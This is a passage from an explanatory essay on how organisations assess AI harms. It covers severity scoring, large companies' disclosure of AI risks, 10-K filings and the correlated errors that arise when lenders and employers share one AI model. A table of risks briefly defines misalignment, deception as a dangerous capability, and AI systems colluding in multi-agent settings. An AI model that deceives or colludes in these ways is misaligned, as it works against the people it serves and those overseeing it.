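Their severity score depends on a ranking of the people harmed. The illustrative ranking puts the general public first, users in the middle and artists last. A type of harm scores highly if most of its annotations concern groups near the top. Political and economic harm scored 0.85, the highest of nine categories, and financial and business harm scored 0.51, the lowest.

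Vei and colleagues found that swapping a few neighbouring groups in the ranking barely changed the order of the categories. They also calculated the range of scores each category could receive under any possible ranking of the groups. Political and economic harm, the top category, could fall to 0.13, while financial and business harm, the last, could never fall below 0.35. A different view of whose harm matters most could therefore reverse the order of these two categories, even with the same annotations.

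### What a decisive experiment would look like

None of these studies isolates the effect of whose losses the severity score measures. To do so, researchers could recruit 80 teams with similar skills and give them the same AI system, documents and time. Half the teams, chosen at random, would rank failures by harm to the organisation, and the rest by harm to everyone affected. Each team would submit its register before anyone knew the results.

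The researchers would then need a record of what went wrong in use. Complaints alone wouldn't be enough, because most of the invented bank's customers with frozen accounts never won redress and many might never complain. The researchers would have to follow up random samples of users and third parties, including people who had reported no problem. Letting a serious known fault continue for an experiment would be wrong, so they could use a past deployment with unpublished results. Planting faults in a copy of the system would be cheaper, but the results would depend on which faults the researchers thought of.

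The main measure would be the share of each group's actual harm that came from failures in a team's top ten. The researchers should also count entries that looked serious but never caused harm, since a team could find more failures by listing everything. If 30 per cent of teams using one method and 60 per cent using the other ranked a particular failure in their top ten, about 40 teams per method would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

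A second comparison would keep the scoring method fixed and add customers or third parties to half the teams, which would help separate the effect of the score from the effect of who takes part. If teams that scored cost to the organisation listed the same failures as other teams but ranked them lower, a second severity column could correct much of the problem. If they never listed those failures, a second column would not add them, and the deployer would need different people or different questions at the start.

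## Harm to society: what the largest companies acknowledge

Even an experiment that followed up users and third parties would miss harms that spread across society and that no single deployer causes. Companies might race to release AI before it is safe, for example, or a few of them might gain control over whole markets. A register that scores only the firm's losses gives managers little reason to list such risks. Outsiders rarely have access to a company's register, but they can read what it publishes.

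### How the researchers read 539 documents

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, examined 200 of the world's largest listed companies: the 100 with the highest market value in December 2025 and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. To estimate results for the top 1,000, the researchers gave each randomly drawn company nine times the weight of a company in the top 100.

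They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, AI policies and sustainability reports. They invited 178 companies to correct the collection, and 16 replied.

The researchers searched the documents for 165 terms, such as "deepfake" and "algorithmic bias", and extracted the text around each match. They then used a language model to label whether the company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks in each passage. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk exists or is relevant, even if it described no response. People independently labelled a random sample of 500 passages, and the model's labels matched theirs at least as well as theirs matched one another's. A human reviewer then checked the evidence for every company and every risk.

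One sentence in one document is enough to pass this test, yet 32 per cent of the top 100 companies acknowledged no AI risk at all. For the top 1,000, the estimate is 62 per cent, plus or minus about eight percentage points.

### The risks that companies named

The top 100 companies acknowledged an average of 2.9 risks each, and five risks made up more than half of the total. The table lists those five alongside some that companies rarely or never acknowledged. The second column gives experts' estimates from a companion survey, and the last gives their ratings of how responsible deployers are for addressing each risk.

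| Risk | Chance of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 | Top 100 companies | The 96 deployers among them | Deployers' responsibility (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 39% | 41% | 43% | 4.3 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 50% | 35% | 34% | 4.1 |
| Fraud and scams | 36% | 29% | 28% | 4.1 |
| Loss of privacy | 44% | 26% | 27% | 4.3 |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 37% | 25% | 24% | 4.0 |
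| Dangerous capabilities | 54% | 4% | 4% | 4.1 |
| Misalignment | 39% | 2% | 2% | 3.8 |
| Multi-agent risks | 34% | 1% | 1% | 4.7 |
| Competitive dynamics | 53% | 0% | 0% | 3.8 |
| Power centralisation | 50% | 0% | 0% | 3.7 |

Dangerous capabilities are abilities, such as deception or hacking, that could cause mass harm. A misaligned system acts against the goals of its designers or users. Multi-agent risks arise when AI systems interact, for example by colluding or by passing on one another's failures. Competitive dynamics are races to build or deploy AI that compromise safety. Power centralisation occurs when those who control advanced AI gain too much power.

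Across all the risks, the researchers found no clear relationship between severity and acknowledgement. This was clearest among the 13 companies that develop general-purpose AI. Eleven of them (85 per cent) acknowledged discrimination and two (15 per cent) acknowledged misalignment, although the experts rated these developers' responsibility for misalignment at 4.9 out of 5.

An acknowledgement doesn't show whose harm the company had in mind. In the weapons and cyberattacks category, for example, a passage from PepsiCo's annual report warns that AI may increase "our cybersecurity risks". PepsiCo is the potential victim, so the same sentence could appear in an enterprise-centred register. L'Oréal's code of ethics, by contrast, discusses a harm to customers: a tool that recommends skin products but works less well for some skin tones. The count includes both, so it probably overstates how many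 companies were thinking about other people.

### The results for deployers

Because 96 of the top 100 companies deploy AI, the deployers' results barely differ from those of the whole group. Twelve of the 96 also develop general-purpose AI, according to the study's list of companies. Without those 12, the share of deployers acknowledging discrimination falls from 43 per cent to about 36 per cent.

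Deployers got their highest responsibility rating from the experts for multi-agent risks, yet only one of the 96 companies acknowledged any. Deployers decide which agents to connect and what each may do, so this gap is harder to excuse than their silence about power centralisation, for which they got their lowest rating. But the ratings for deployers range only from 3.7 to 4.7, so any link between responsibility and acknowledgement would be hard to detect.

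Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported a measure to reduce AI risk, but only 68 acknowledged any of the 24 specific risks. At least three therefore described safeguards without naming a specific risk. Companies also rarely said which risk a safeguard addressed, so an outsider can't judge whether it would work.

### How 272 experts ranked severity

The severity estimates come from Saeri and colleagues' earlier survey of 272 experts, which ran in three rounds from September to November 2025. Experts rated severity only for risks in their own fields, so 34 to 163 people rated each risk. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). In the later rounds, experts saw each other's ratings and reasons and could revise their own.

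Suppose an expert gave the five levels 10, 15, 25, 30 and 20 points. That expert would be putting the chance of severe or catastrophic harm at 30 + 20 = 50 per cent. The expected severity would be:

0.10 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.35

The five most severe risks had average scores between 3.44 and 3.49, so their order means little. These estimates assume that companies and governments add no new measures against AI risk.

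The experts may also have overestimated the danger. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried. The ranking would stay the same if all the specialists exaggerated equally, but different specialists rated different risks, so a risk could rank high partly because the people who rated it were more worried.

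The ranking also measures danger to the world rather than relevance to one company. A soft-drink maker can say little about a race between AI developers, so its silence is weak evidence of neglect.

Public statements are also a poor guide to internal registers, because a company may track a serious risk privately or publish a principle that nobody applies. Several leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, were not publicly listed when the researchers drew the sample, so the results leave out work such as OpenAI's tests for catastrophic abilities. The finding that companies rarely acknowledge misalignment therefore applies only to large listed developers.

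### What companies tell investors

Companies have less freedom over what they disclose to investors. Every year, a public company in the United States must file a form called a 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission, describing the most significant risks to the company or its shares. A false or incomplete filing can lead to penalties and lawsuits.

In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 of these filings from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI in the risk section rose from 4 per cent for 2020 to 43 per cent for 2024. For 2024, 26 per cent of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business.

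The researchers then closely read the AI passages in 50 companies' filings. On average, a filing had 11 sentences about legal risks, such as the cost of complying with new rules, eight about competition, five about risks to society and two about reputation. None of the 50 companies mentioned job losses caused by AI, environmental harm from AI, dangerous capabilities or multi-agent risks.

Companies can describe even a harm to other people as a cost to themselves. Cognizant, a technology services firm, warned that testing AI for problems such as bias could "potentially impact our profit margins". In their filings, companies also warned investors that they might fall behind in the AI race, whereas the experts worried that companies would move too fast.

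These omissions result partly from the rules, which require a filing to cover only risks that are material to the company. The MIT team, which also read sustainability reports, found that 16 per cent of the top 100 companies acknowledged environmental harm. The two samples differ, but the contrast suggests that some companies discuss a harm to society in one document and leave it out of another written for investors. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that fear of liability may discourage companies from admitting technical faults.

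### Three lenders and one model

A company could disclose everything in its register and still leave out harms that arise only from many deployers together. Suppose 10,000 people who would repay a loan apply to the same three lenders at once. Each lender uses AI to assess applications and wrongly refuses 10 per cent of these people.

If the lenders' errors are independent, the chance that all three refuse the same sound applicant is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, so ten people can't borrow from any of the three. If the lenders share one model, with the same data and threshold, they all refuse the same 1,000 people, or 10 per cent. Each lender records 1,000 wrongful refusals in both cases.

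This matters even if the lenders share only some of their errors. In the next table, some of each lender's errors come from a shared fault, such as a gap in common training data, and the rest are independent.

| Share of errors from a shared fault | Wrongful refusals in each lender's register | Sound applicants whom all three refuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10 |
| One in ten | 1,000 | 107 |
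| Half | 1,000 | 501 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A consumer-centred register would not show the difference either. Suppose a refusal costs an applicant $50 in time if another lender approves them, but $3,000 if none does and they have to borrow at a much higher price. The applicants' total loss is about $180,000 if the lenders' errors are independent and $3 million if the lenders share a model. A lender that assumes refused applicants can go elsewhere would enter about $50 per refusal in both cases. To score the harm correctly, it would need to know what the other lenders had decided.

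A more accurate model can make the problem worse if every lender uses it. If the shared model wrongly refused only 5 per cent of sound applicants, every lender's register would improve and total wrongful refusals would halve. But 500 people would be unable to borrow anywhere, compared with ten when the lenders used separate, less accurate models. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved the related result that when several firms adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for any one firm that uses it alone.

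Shared models are common partly because few organisations can afford to build their own, according to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023). Buying from different suppliers may not be enough to avoid shared errors. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) reports experiments in which sharing training data reliably made bad outcomes fall on the same people more often. Sharing a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to different tasks, had mixed effects that depended heavily on how they adapted it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models' errors are strongly correlated.

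### Repeated rejection in hiring

The best evidence from real use comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about four million applications to 156 employers that all used one supplier, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as trust and willingness to take risks. The supplier's models compared their play with that of people already in the job and recommended some of the applicants. Pymetrics reused game results for up to 330 days, so a person who applied again in that period was judged on the same results.

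Ten per cent of people who applied for four positions were not recommended for any of them. The models rejected 41.8 per cent of applications on average. If every decision were independent at that rate, only about 3 per cent of people would be rejected all four times (0.418⁴). Four per cent of those who applied for ten positions were rejected every time. The researchers' own calculation, which used the actual rejection rate for each position, also showed more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

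For comparison, they reanalysed an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. The number of applicants whom every firm rejected matched the number expected by chance. These firms probably used a mixture of methods and suppliers, which supports the explanation that a common supplier links the outcomes. But the two datasets also differ in job types and in what counts as success, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

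No applicant was rejected by all of the supplier's models. The researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. In a more realistic simulation, people had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues argue that most earlier research took the employer's perspective and overlooked these links between employers' decisions.

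Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested language models from ten developers. Each model chose between two invented candidates for a job, and the researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, sex or age. They called a candidate systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked that candidate less than half the time. Ten independent coin tosses would produce that result about 1 per cent of the time. The rate of systemic exclusion was 5.6 per cent before post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give useful answers, and 17.3 per cent after it.

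Most of the increase probably came from better judgement. After post-training, the models gave more weight to skills and experience, so they more often rated the same candidate as weaker. They also favoured younger people more, excluding 20.1 per cent of older candidates but only 14.5 per cent of younger ones. In the pymetrics data, too, nobody knows how many of the rejected applicants would have done the job well. Repeated rejection is wrong only to the extent that the rejections are mistaken or unfair, as they all are in the lending example.

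### When the number of places is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that a shared algorithm doesn't necessarily exclude more people. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten will end up without a job however the employers choose. Hedden and Raghavan work through a case in which two firms hire one person each, in turn, from three candidates. A given candidate has a one in three chance of going without a job whether the firms use the same random ranking (the candidate comes last in two of the six possible rankings) or separate ones (the candidate is left out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs).

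They concede that the result changes if firms accept everyone above a fixed score. More people are then accepted when firms use different algorithms. This exception covers a lender that approves every applicant above a threshold, unless it has only a fixed sum to lend. The objection is therefore stronger for jobs than for loans.

Even for jobs, the number excluded in one round doesn't show how long exclusion lasts. One unchanging algorithm could exclude the same ten people year after year, whereas varied algorithms would spread exclusion across more people. But Hedden and Raghavan make the good point that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one shared algorithm than in many. In the lending example, one successful audit could help all 1,000 excluded people at once.

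### Whether to leave these harms to regulators

A single lender can't see whom other lenders have refused, so there is a good case for giving the problem to a regulator. Bone and colleagues recommend standard audits by central regulators, which could measure how far different firms' biases overlap. Saeri and colleagues make a similar argument about power centralisation and inequality. They attribute these risks largely to market structure, which competition policy and labour protections can change but a company's safety team can't. A company that holds back alone also puts itself at a disadvantage while its competitors carry on.

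Leaving everything to regulators risks the "accountability sink" that the same researchers warn of, in which many organisations share responsibility and none acts on it. The experts' ratings also imply that deployers shouldn't just wait for a regulator. A lender can ask its supplier how many competitors use the same model, and ask a sample of refused applicants whether they found a loan elsewhere. Bone and colleagues suggest that firms could also tune models on their own data instead of common public datasets.

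A lender may even profit from using a different model. Suppose one of the three replaces the shared model with an independent one that makes as many errors. The number of sound applicants whom all three refuse falls from 1,000 to 100, and the lender becomes the only option for the other 900. If applicants with several offers divide evenly among the lenders, its loans to sound borrowers rise from 3,000 to 3,600. But it can see this opportunity only if it knows that its competitors share a model.

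The MIT team proposes that large companies report publicly on a few common risks, others that particularly threaten their sector, and those their role makes them responsible for. Deployers would have to report on multi-agent risks. The precedent is climate reporting. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to publish their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 per cent relative to European competitors.

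Emissions are easier to report, however, because each company can measure its own, whereas a lender cannot calculate from its own records how often its errors coincide with other lenders'. Each lender could report which model, version and threshold it uses, and a regulator could then send the same test applications to all of them and count the sound applications that every lender refuses.
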